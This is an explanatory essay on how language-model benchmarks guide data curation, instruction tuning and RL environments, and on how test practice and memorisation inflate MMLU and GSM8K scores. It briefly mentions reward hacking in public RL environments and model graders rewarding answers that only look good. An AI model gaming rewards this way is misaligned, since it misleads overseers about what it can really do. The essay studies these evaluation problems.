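Among the 300 possible pairs of 25 datasets, the dataset that did better with 150-million-parameter models also did better with 1-billion-parameter models about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The smaller models needed roughly 2% of the computation. The chance that the top dataset overall stays on top is a separate figure, which depends on how close the leading datasets are. Mistakes are most likely between nearly equal datasets, where the wrong choice makes little difference.

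Some mistakes come from noise. Others occur because one dataset works better for small models and another for larger ones, so their scores cross as the models grow. In principle, a developer could predict a crossing by training models of several sizes and extrapolating the trend. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none beat ranking the datasets at a single model size with the same amount of computation.

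The small model's learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, can also affect which data a developer chooses. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), which draws on more than 20,000 training runs, reports that dataset rankings from small models trained with the usual learning rates only roughly matched those from large models, with a rank correlation below 0.75. With much lower learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92.

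These checks cover models of up to 1 billion parameters in *DataDecide* and about 7 billion in *DataComp-LM*. They don't show how well the rankings hold for the much larger models that companies sell.

### Benchmarks too noisy to use

Suppose that one dataset is truly better than another by d points on some benchmark, and that luck adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each score. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of σ√2, and a developer who picks the higher score is right with probability

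Φ(d / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a real difference of one point, the probability is 92% if σ is half a point, but only 64% if σ is two points. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to two points between repeated runs of their largest models on most tasks.

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) proposes a low-compute way to identify which benchmarks can guide the choice of pretraining data. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is how much one model's score varies between checkpoints near the end of training, also divided by its average. Benchmarks with a high signal-to-noise ratio tended to have high decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79.

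The table gives their results for using 150-million-parameter models to predict the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models. The last column uses bits per byte instead of the usual score. Bits per byte measures how improbable the text of the correct answer is under the model.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
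| ARC Easy (school science) | 21.0 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| SocialIQA (social common sense) | 5.5 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1.9 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 1.2 | 46.0% | 76.7% |

Small models solve so few math problems that the differences between their usual scores are mostly luck. A developer who uses those scores to choose pretraining data for mathematics would do about as well choosing at random.

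Adding tasks does not necessarily help. Heineman and colleagues found that 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects predicted rankings 2.6 percentage points more accurately than the full test. They suggest that noisy subjects may contain more faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions had errors, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios. About seven would be expected by chance, so this evidence is weak.

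Dropping noisy benchmarks is sensible, and both earlier projects did it. Penedo and colleagues kept only tests on which small models scored above chance, improved steadily and varied little between runs. Li and colleagues chose their core tasks for low variance. But dropping benchmarks also changes what the selected data is good for, because text that mainly teaches mathematics, programming or long-form writing is favored only if it also improves scores on the remaining tests.

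Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, research papers, code and Stack Exchange posts. This helped models trained on weaker web datasets but lowered the core average by 1.2 points for the model trained on their best dataset. A developer who followed the average would have left all of that material out. Li and colleagues added code and mathematics to the data for their final model because they wanted it to be broadly useful. They still report that models trained on their data are weaker at code and mathematics, and attribute this to their focus on language understanding.

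With bits per byte, some of the excluded abilities can be counted again. A small model that cannot write a working program may still assign correct programs a higher probability than another small model does. Magnusson and colleagues found that a similar measure, the probability of the correct answer, correctly predicted about 80% of the time which datasets would give the better programming scores at 1 billion parameters. For mathematics, its predictions were hardly better than chance. The high figures for mathematics in the table come from using bits per byte at both model sizes, so they concern the probability the larger model assigns to a correct solution, not its ability to produce one.

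### What developers disclose

Hugging Face tested different mixes of FineWeb-Edu and the DCLM data and chose 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM. According to *SmolLM2*, this mix nearly matched FineWeb-Edu alone on MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA. Mixing is reasonable when two datasets have different strengths, but Hugging Face still used benchmarks to choose the proportions.

*Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on a family of open models, gives a fuller account. The developers expanded their benchmark suite to avoid fitting the model to any one ability, giving priority to science, medicine, mathematics and code. For small experiments, which went up to 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, they used bits per byte, and they removed benchmarks that were too noisy or left them out of the averages. They also grouped benchmarks that ranked 70 existing models similarly and averaged each group separately, so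 a gain in code could not hide a loss in science.

The developers kept four benchmarks out of development and ran them only after the release. The 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than its predecessor, OLMo 2, on all four: scores rose from 64.6% to 77.6% on BBH, from 8.2% to 21.8% on a set of Python problems, from 22.0% to 29.6% on a mathematics test, and from 46.9% to 49.7% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This is some of the best evidence that aiming at a broad suite can produce gains beyond it. But the four tests resemble others in the suite, and the developers changed more than the choice of web text. For example, they assembled a new 100-billion-token mix for a later stage of training, with many mathematics, code and question-answering tasks.

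An average can hide losses even on the benchmarks it includes, as it did for the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. The model's score on *Jeopardy!* questions, which test recall of facts, fell from 70.8% to 60.4%, while its score on DROP, which tests reasoning about a given passage, rose from 61.5% to 71.5%. Both belong to the same group of question-answering tests, whose average barely moved, from 72.4 to 72.5. An emphasis on mathematics and code may have left less room for trivia, but the scores alone cannot confirm that.

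Some researchers choose mixtures without benchmarks. *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026) first trains a model on equal parts of five sources, including Reddit, research papers and general web text. It then trains a small add-on for each source, blends the add-ons in 20 different proportions, and measures how well each blend predicts unseen text from all five. An equation fitted to these results determines the mixture for the rest of training. Because Reddit is one of the five sources, a mixture that made the model much worse at predicting Reddit would score worse for it. The eight-benchmark average used by Penedo and colleagues had no such penalty. The developer still has to choose the sources, and a model that predicts Reddit well is not necessarily good at answering the questions people post there.

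## Training one model on many tasks

Developers can use a suite to choose pretraining data without training the model on the suite's tasks. There is also a good argument for training on such tasks directly, though this may seem more likely to spoil the benchmark. A model trained on one task can raise its score with tricks that work only on that task. Few tricks work on a thousand different tasks, so a model trained on all of them may do better by learning what they have in common, such as how to follow an instruction exactly. If so, training on enough tasks should also make a model better at tasks outside the set. Researchers have been testing this prediction since 2021.

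### Turning datasets into instructions

In 2021, most language datasets covered a single task, each in its own format. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, rewrote 62 of them as instructions in ordinary English. For example, a dataset of movie reviews labeled positive or negative became requests to judge a reviewer's opinion. They wrote ten templates for each dataset, including up to three that reversed the task, such as by asking the model to write a review. They then trained a Google model with 137 billion parameters on a mixture of these datasets and called the result FLAN. Researchers call this method instruction tuning.

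Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on types of task it had not been trained on, giving it an instruction but no worked examples. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. For each cluster they tested, they trained a separate model on the others. When they tested natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another), they also left the paraphrase datasets out of training, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is so similar.

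FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when both were tested without worked examples. GPT-3 had different pretraining, so the fairer comparison is with FLAN's own starting model, and instruction tuning improved on that model for most datasets. The exceptions were mainly sentence-completion tests of common sense and of working out what a pronoun refers to. FLAN beat its starting model on only three of seven such tests. Pretraining already teaches a model to complete sentences, so an instruction adds little.

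*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) reported similar results a month later with T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. The team trained T0 on 39 datasets, using prompts that 36 contributors had written in deliberately varied styles, and held out four types of task at once. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets at about a sixteenth of the size. The team used T0's median score across all prompts rather than its best score, which makes the result more convincing. They also tested T0 on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, including logic puzzles unlike anything in the training data. On 13 of them, at least one version of T0 beat every ordinary language model in the comparison.

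Google then scaled up both the model and the collection of tasks. Flan-PaLM has 540 billion parameters, and according to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024), Google trained it on 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets in 146 categories. It outperformed the original PaLM by 9.4% on average. Its training data came partly from T0's collection, as the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) shows, and also included problems with step-by-step solutions.

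### Why hold out a whole type of task

Researchers usually test a trained model on questions held out from each dataset. This detects memorization, but not tricks that work on the whole dataset. For example, a model trained on half the questions in BBH's geometric shapes task could learn to count the Ls in each SVG path and get the other half right.

In the notation of the first section, a score S is the sum of general capability G and everything specific to the test, E. Training can raise E in two ways. It can teach the model tricks for one type of task, or habits that help on almost any test, such as choosing from the listed options. Using Δ for a change, the gains are roughly

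gain on new questions = ΔG + ΔE(type) + ΔE(format)

gain on a new type of task = ΔG + ΔE(format).

Holding out a whole category of tasks tests whether a model improves on kinds of task it hasn't trained on. In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) used three kinds of test, each further from the training data: new questions from familiar tasks, new tasks from familiar categories, and tasks from unfamiliar categories. They also searched for overlapping text between training and test tasks and checked about 14,000 suspicious pairs by hand. Their instruction-tuned models outperformed the original models on all three kinds of test.

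Google's tests of the larger Flan collection separated training tasks from test tasks less strictly than FLAN's did. The training data excluded MMLU and BBH but included many question-answering datasets, and MMLU is itself a question-answering test. A gain on MMLU is therefore evidence of transfer to a new dataset of a familiar type, while FLAN's gain on natural language inference is evidence of transfer to a type of task absent from training.

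Even the strictest test does not remove the effect of prompt format, which can be large. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on the same tasks from Google's collection, one with prompts that contain worked examples and one without. When tested on MMLU with worked examples in the prompt, the first version scored 52.4% and the second 38.7%, a gap of nearly 14 points due to practice with that kind of prompt.

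GPT-3 probably lost points in a similar way. When Sanh and colleagues gave it ten differently worded prompts for one inference dataset, it scored close to chance on nine of them. Wei and colleagues found that FLAN did much worse on held-out tasks when trained on the same data without the instructions. Much of what instruction tuning taught was therefore how to work out what somebody is asking for. That ability is transferable, since people give chatbots instructions all day, but it is narrower than an improvement in knowledge or reasoning.

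### What happened as the number of tasks grew

Wei and colleagues held out three task clusters and trained on one to seven of the others. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it was still rising at seven. Sanh and colleagues increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55, and the median score rose both times on all five held-out datasets they compared.

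Longpre and colleagues carried out the largest of these experiments, training models of five sizes on random selections of between 8 and 1,873 tasks. On tasks that were always part of the training, scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined somewhat, less so for larger models. On MMLU, which was never part of it, scores kept rising for all but the smallest model. The rise was roughly log-linear, meaning that

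score ≈ a + b log(number of tasks).

Under this formula, every doubling adds the same number of points, so going from 800 tasks to 1,600 helps only as much as going from 100 to 200. Still, beyond 200 tasks, the models became slightly worse at the tasks they were trained on and better at unseen ones, as one would expect if breadth forces a model to learn what tasks share.

Longpre and colleagues removed the reversed tasks, such as writing a question to fit a given answer, from the training data. The average score on practised tasks stayed at 73.8%, while the MMLU score fell from 50.3% to 41.7%. A developer who watched only the practised tasks could easily have missed the drop.

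But the number of tasks is a poor measure of breadth. More than 1,500 of the 1,836 tasks came from one earlier collection, and different collections define a task differently. Longpre and colleagues warn that adding tasks may stop helping if developers ignore variety and quality.

Model size may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters and below worse at held-out tasks, and suggested that about 40 training tasks had used up a small model's capacity. Sanh and colleagues saw gains at 3 billion parameters, and point to their more varied prompts and a different kind of pretraining, in which the model fills in missing words. Limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because Longpre and colleagues saw gains in models smaller than that, using the same family of pretrained models as T0.

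### Learning from graded attempts

Instruction tuning teaches a model to reproduce existing answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and learns from the successful ones, so developers need a way to grade answers but don't need example answers. By late 2025, reinforcement learning had become the main way to train a model on many tasks at once. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its open models, describes the leading edge of the field as training on ever more diverse environments so that models learn "increasingly general capabilities."

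An environment consists of a task, tools for working on it, the data or software the tools act on, and a grader. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives an example in which the model must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, and cheaper hotels bring different limits. The model can call functions that look up hotels or restaurants in a database, and it submits its plan with another function. A short program then checks the plan against every condition, which is easier than searching the many possible combinations for a valid plan.

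DeepSeek used an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, to build 1,827 environments of this kind. For each one, the agent filled a database with information from the web and wrote the tools. It then invented a simple task, wrote one program to solve it and another to check the solution, and gradually made the task harder. The solving program could use only the environment's tools, which ensured that a model could also solve the task with them.

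The grader's verdict becomes a number, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The model attempts each task several times, and DeepSeek's method credits each attempt with

advantage = its reward − average reward of all attempts at the task.

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore discard tasks at both extremes. DeepSeek kept only the synthetic tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. NVIDIA dropped prompts that its model answered correctly every time, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026).

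This method favors tasks whose answers a program can check. For open-ended requests, DeepSeek used another model to grade answers against criteria written for each prompt, but a model is more likely than a program to give a high score to an answer that only looks good.

### Environments that resemble benchmarks

A benchmark for agents has the same parts as a training environment, so researchers can easily turn one into the other, and they often do so openly. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists systems trained on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark; ALFWorld, a simulated household; and BFCL v3, a test of whether models call software functions correctly. Researchers had already used benchmarks as training data for instruction tuning. One version of T0 was trained on most of SuperGLUE two years after SuperGLUE appeared as a test.

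Large developers usually build new training tasks, but these often resemble benchmark tasks. DeepSeek collected 24,667 programming tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The model receives a bug report and has to change the code, and the grader runs tests to see whether the bug is gone and everything else still works. SWE-bench grades models in the same way. DeepSeek reported 73.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark's problems, so this is training on the test task, as the first section defined it. Fixing bugs that tests can detect is one of the few kinds of real programming work that a computer can grade, so benchmark designers and developers both have reason to choose it, even if the developers aren't trying to raise the score. The score is good evidence that the model can fix such bugs, but weaker evidence about programming work that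 tests cannot grade.

A model can also learn to exploit or depend on the software around a task. This software, called a harness, presents a test to the model, gives it tools and memory, and records its answers. NVIDIA trained a later model with many harnesses to keep it from adapting to any one of them, as *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) explains.

Developers' counts of environments are hard to compare.

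| Model | Environments | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, synthetic tasks only | 1,827 | 4,417 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 21 | – |
| Avalon-M1 | 147 | 2,201,439 |

DeepSeek's environments have between two and three tasks each, while those in *Avalon-M1* (2026) average about 15,000. NVIDIA's 21 environments cover whole fields such as mathematics, safety and long documents. DeepSeek also trained on the programming tasks, 50,275 web searches and 5,908 problems to solve by running code. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) suggests separating three things that developers often treat as one: more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and new environments with their own rules. Only new environments add the kind of breadth that matters for transfer.

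The quality of environments also varies. Avalon-M1's developers had trouble with nearly all the publicly available environments they used, including incomplete task descriptions and reward hacking. A large collection offers little protection if many of its environments have such faults.

### Does the training carry over?

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) shows scores on many benchmarks rising steadily during a single training run on many environments. But those benchmarks mostly test the same fields as the environments, so the gains are weak evidence of transfer to other fields. In a more informative comparison, NVIDIA reports that training Nemotron 3 Super on all 21 environments together gave stable gains, while training on just one caused severe losses on other benchmarks.

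In a closer test, DeepSeek trained a model by reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone. Its scores rose substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose tools and environments were not in the training. One of them, τ²-bench, has a model handle requests from simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. An earlier DeepSeek model with reinforcement learning only in programming and web search showed no such improvement, which suggests that the variety of the synthetic tasks mattered. However, trip planning and customer service both involve looking things up in a database under a list of rules, so this is transfer to new tasks of a familiar type.

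Independent studies of narrower training have found less favorable results. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open models with their versions before reinforcement learning. For most models, this training covered only mathematics, programming or both. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the fields covered and fell by 3.19 points in others. Results varied widely between models. One small model trained on mathematics gained 5.1 points there and 1.7 points elsewhere, while a programming model gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 in others. If the models count equally, the programming model alone accounts for about 1.3 points of the average loss.

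The 18 models also differ in many ways besides their training tasks. Hu and colleagues therefore trained three copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from a single field. Training on mathematics improved results in programming and vice versa, but neither improved results in law, finance or medicine. Training on knowledge-heavy subjects also improved results in mathematics and programming. With 1.5 billion parameters, the model may have stored too little about law or medicine for better reasoning to help.

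*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that some models' gains in mathematics did not carry over to other abilities, but that gains carried over better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions.

None of these single-field results refutes the argument for breadth, which predicts that narrow training will transfer badly. Experiments that vary the number of training environments are more relevant. *RLVE* (2025) compares training on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with each set containing the smaller ones, and tests on 50 others. For all four models, training on more environments improved results on the held-out ones. The amount of data can't easily explain this, because even a single environment could generate unlimited problems. This is the clearest support for breadth among the recent studies, although the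 test environments came from the same project as the training environments and may share their style.

*Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) found almost no benefit from simply adding more environments. A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 49.2 before training, 50.2 after training on 50 environments and 50.4 after training on 300. Combining environments into composite problems worked better, raising the average to 50.8 with 50 environments and 51.9 with 300. The paper proposes this method, so its researchers had less reason to get the most out of ordinary training. Still, the result suggests that training on 300 environments can add little over training on 50 if they require much the same skills.

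Two other studies are harder to interpret. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that tool-use scores rose as the number of environments increased from 50 to 75 to 85, and infers diminishing returns from the smaller second gain. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain should be smaller even if each environment helped equally. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 synthetic programming problems in four environments did better at mathematics than one trained on 25,000 real contest problems. The two sets differed in both the source of the problems and the number of environments, so either could explain the result.

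The demands of a training environment may matter more than the number of environments. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one of four environments at a time and tested it on the other three. In early runs, scores rose on the training environment and fell on the unseen ones. The losses were smallest when the training environment required long plans and gave the model a lot of information to sort through. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box around a grid, prepared the model better for a simulated science laboratory than ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld's household tasks look much more like laboratory work.

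Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, so Liu and colleagues tested part of the explanation directly by adding small amounts of irrelevant text to the model's training inputs. The tasks stayed the same, but the model had to pick out the relevant information, and it generalised better to unseen environments. Having the model reason step by step during training also improved its results in unseen environments, even when it did not raise the score on the training task. A developer who looked only at the training task score could have rejected both changes.

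## Test practice and memorised questions in MMLU and GSM8K

Training on many tasks can improve a model on tasks it has never seen, but it also gives the model practice at the kinds of question that benchmarks contain. A high score on MMLU or GSM8K can come from the ability the test is meant to measure, from practice with that kind of test, or from memory of the questions. Changing the questions removes the benefit of memory but not of practice.

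Researchers have used this difference by giving every model the same practice and seeing which ones keep their lead, or by writing new questions that closely resemble the old ones and seeing which scores fall.

### Newer models at equal compute

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) took the first approach, testing 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Base models have finished pretraining but not the later training that turns them into assistants.

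"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" splits models into those from before and after November 2023, because around then developers' reports began to mention practices that amount to training on the test task. The developers of Qwen, for example, mixed instructions and answers into their pretraining data. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining data to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 with data ablations, which compare the benchmark scores of models trained on different data, much as the FineWeb project did.

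Newer models often use more computation, which would improve their scores anyway. To allow for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated each model's pretraining compute as six arithmetic operations per parameter per training token. They then fitted the equation

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

A is the model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, and r is the score from random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU. Small models often score no better than that, and c is the value of log C at which scores start to rise. The max term is zero below c, and above it accuracy rises by α for each unit increase in log C. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones with the same compute.

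Suppose α were 0.2 for each tenfold increase in compute and scores began to rise at 10²² operations. An older model trained with 10²³ operations should then score 0.25 + 0.20, or 45%, on MMLU. If θ were 0.073, a newer model with the same compute should score 52.3%.

The equation gives newer models the same lead at every size, even when the models are too small to beat chance. This is a simplification, but the equation accounted for more than 90% of the variation in scores on both benchmarks. The newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. Models from the same family tend to share data and methods, so the significance tests grouped results by family instead of treating all 56 as independent. Both leads were still statistically significant.

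### The same practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 math problems from two public collections. The fine-tuning took very little compute compared with pretraining.

After the fine-tuning, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on each benchmark and no longer significant. Older models gained much more than newer ones, as one would expect if the newer models had already practised. Some older models went from chance to more than ten points above it.

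Fine-tuning also changed comparisons between developers. Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and every model in the Pythia family scored about the same as random guessing. Afterwards, all three families reached similar scores for a given amount of compute. Models moved an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and one moved 16 places. The apparent progress since November 2023, measured by the best score available at each level of compute, shrank to roughly a sixth on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

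The fine-tuning settings could have favored older models. To check this for MMLU, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried five learning rates on each newer model and used the best one, while older models kept their original settings. The newer models went from half a point behind the older ones to half a point ahead, and neither difference was significant.

### Recreating the gap

If practice explains the newer models' lead, giving older models practice should produce a similar lead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the larger older models and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When the researchers then fine-tuned both groups further, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

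This shows that practice could have produced the lead, but so could other causes. A second, more specific check used two common ways of asking a model a question with four possible answers. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all four and the model picks a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the software takes whichever answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation. A model that has learned the material should do well in both formats, but practice at picking letters helps only in the first.

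Newer models had no significant lead over older ones on ARC and HellaSwag, which normally use the cloze format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recast both as multiple-choice tests with the same questions, newer models led by more than 11 points. They also converted MMLU from multiple choice to cloze, and the newer models' lead on it almost disappeared.

| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
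|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| MMLU, cloze | 0.8 points | – |
| ARC, multiple choice | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| ARC, cloze | 0.1 points | – |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 points | – |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

The table gives the size of each gap, and none below two points was significant. The newer models' lead on MMLU therefore seems to come mostly from being better at multiple-choice questions, not from knowing more. This is a problem of construct validity, since MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge.

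The result also counts against memorization as the main cause. A model that had memorized the answers to MMLU should have done better in the cloze format too. Memorization could help more with multiple choice if the copies of MMLU in the training data included the lettered options, but that would not explain why a lead of similar size appeared on ARC and HellaSwag when the format changed.

### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

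On some benchmarks, small models score near chance, and scores rise sharply once models pass a certain size. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. They are hard to predict from tests of smaller models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice makes this pattern much weaker. They fine-tuned the older models on multiple-choice questions and tested them on MMLU during fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, scores began to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the compute used to train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. This threshold fell to 5.6 × 10²¹ after 6,400 examples and to 5.6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000, close to the compute used for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. A straight line relating accuracy to log compute explained 63% of the variation before fine-tuning and 95% after it.

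The small models had probably learned some of the material during pretraining but could not show it by choosing a letter. An earlier explanation for the sharp rise on MMLU was that accuracy gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore also used the Brier score, which depends on the probability a model gives to each option. The sharp rise remained, so scoring alone does not explain it. With the cloze format, progress was smoother even when measured by accuracy.

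GSM8K followed a similar pattern, but the explanation may be different. Fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of math problems can teach a small model to solve them, so its later success does not show that it already had the ability. Developers can still forecast how well a large model will do after training on a task by fine-tuning small models on the same task and extrapolating, if suitable training data exists.

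### What equal fine-tuning leaves open

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training on the test task to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 meters above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organizers did not ban altitude training afterwards, and athletes came to see it as good preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think it is futile to forbid training for benchmarks, and prefer to give every model the same preparation.

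Equal preparation makes the comparison fairer, but it does not show whether the original lead reflected a useful skill. Picking a letter from a list is of little use outside tests. Solving a word problem in several steps is useful, though, and an older model that has just trained on 600,000 math problems has probably become better at math. The equal GSM8K scores show that a modest amount of training can close the gap, but the newer models may still have been better at math before the older ones had that training. No format change like the one used for MMLU has separated test-taking skill from math ability on GSM8K.

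Unadjusted scores are more useful to someone who plans to use a model as released, because they measure how well it can already do the math. Adjusted scores are more useful to a company that will fine-tune a base model for its own work, since that training may erase the differences caused by test practice. They are also better for judging whether a developer has found a more efficient way to pretrain, because unadjusted scores include the effect of practice.

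The comparison at equal training compute also leaves out reductions in the compute needed to run a model. Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used about as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion, and their results were similar. In the regression this counts as no progress, but the newer model has about a ninth as many parameters, so running it takes much less compute.

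The adjustment assumes that fine-tuning gives models so much practice that earlier practice no longer matters, which is hard to test. This may not hold on harder benchmarks. After fine-tuning, the newer models' lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest level of MATH, and both leads remained significant. Newer models may have a real advantage on these tests, or the fine-tuning may have prepared models poorly for them. Most of the practice questions had four options, while MMLU Pro has ten. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut MMLU Pro to four options per question, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 to 1.6 points, which was no longer significant. This suggests that poor preparation explains the remaining lead on MMLU Pro better than a real advantage does.

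A real difference can exist even when a result isn't statistically significant. In a related analysis, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated how much of the newer models' lead was not due to practice. For GSM8K the estimate was zero, with a standard error of 3.2 points, so a real difference of up to about six points in either direction is compatible with the data. For MMLU the standard error was only 0.9 points, so the evidence that practice explains nearly the whole lead is much stronger there.

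The date of training may also reflect other differences between models. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models by language instead, those trained on both English and Chinese led those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. Equal fine-tuning removed that lead too. This supports the idea that practice matters, but it also means the pattern is not specific to the November 2023 dividing line. The newest models tested date from June 2024, so the experiment does not show how much of the progress since then comes from practice.

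### New photographs for ImageNet

Researchers need new questions to test directly for memorisation, because equal fine-tuning leaves the test questions unchanged. But a lower score on new questions may only mean that they are harder, as an experiment with image classifiers showed.

ImageNet is a benchmark in which a model sorts photographs into categories. By 2019 researchers had been competing on the same test images for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new set of 10,000 images by following the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave the workers who checked them similar instructions. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark.

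Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. It would be natural to conclude that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images. To test this, Recht and colleagues divided the drop into three parts:

drop = advantage from adapting to the old images + difference in difficulty + luck.

With 10,000 images, luck accounts for about one point at most. If adaptation explained the rest, later models should have suffered the largest drops, because their developers had had more time to tune them to the test. The opposite happened. On ImageNet, the scores closely followed the line

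new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

with accuracy in percent. A model with 60% on the old images should score about 46% on the new ones, and a model with 80% about 69%. The better model's lead grows from 20 points to 22. The ranking of models hardly changed.

A difference in difficulty is the more likely explanation. Recht and colleagues assembled three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs, all correctly labeled. The versions differed in how many workers had to agree that a photograph matched its label. Compared with the original test, average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on one version and 3.2 on another, and rose by 2.1 on the third. This detail of image selection therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

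The experiment cannot rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by the same amount, but an equal increase would not affect the choice between models. ImageNet is therefore good evidence that a benchmark can remain useful after years as a selection target. It is weaker evidence about language models. Most of the ImageNet models learned from the same training images, so their developers competed mainly through model design and settings, whereas developers of language models choose their own training data and may include the test questions.

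### A second set of grade-school problems

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to GSM8K. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, spent about $180,000 on a new test called GSM1k. Human writers, who could not use language models, saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. In one, the model must work out how much a street musician spends on guitar strings in a year if he breaks three a week and each costs $3.

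Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem where the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team removed another 170 to match the sizes of the answers in GSM8K, because large numbers are harder for models. This left 1,205.

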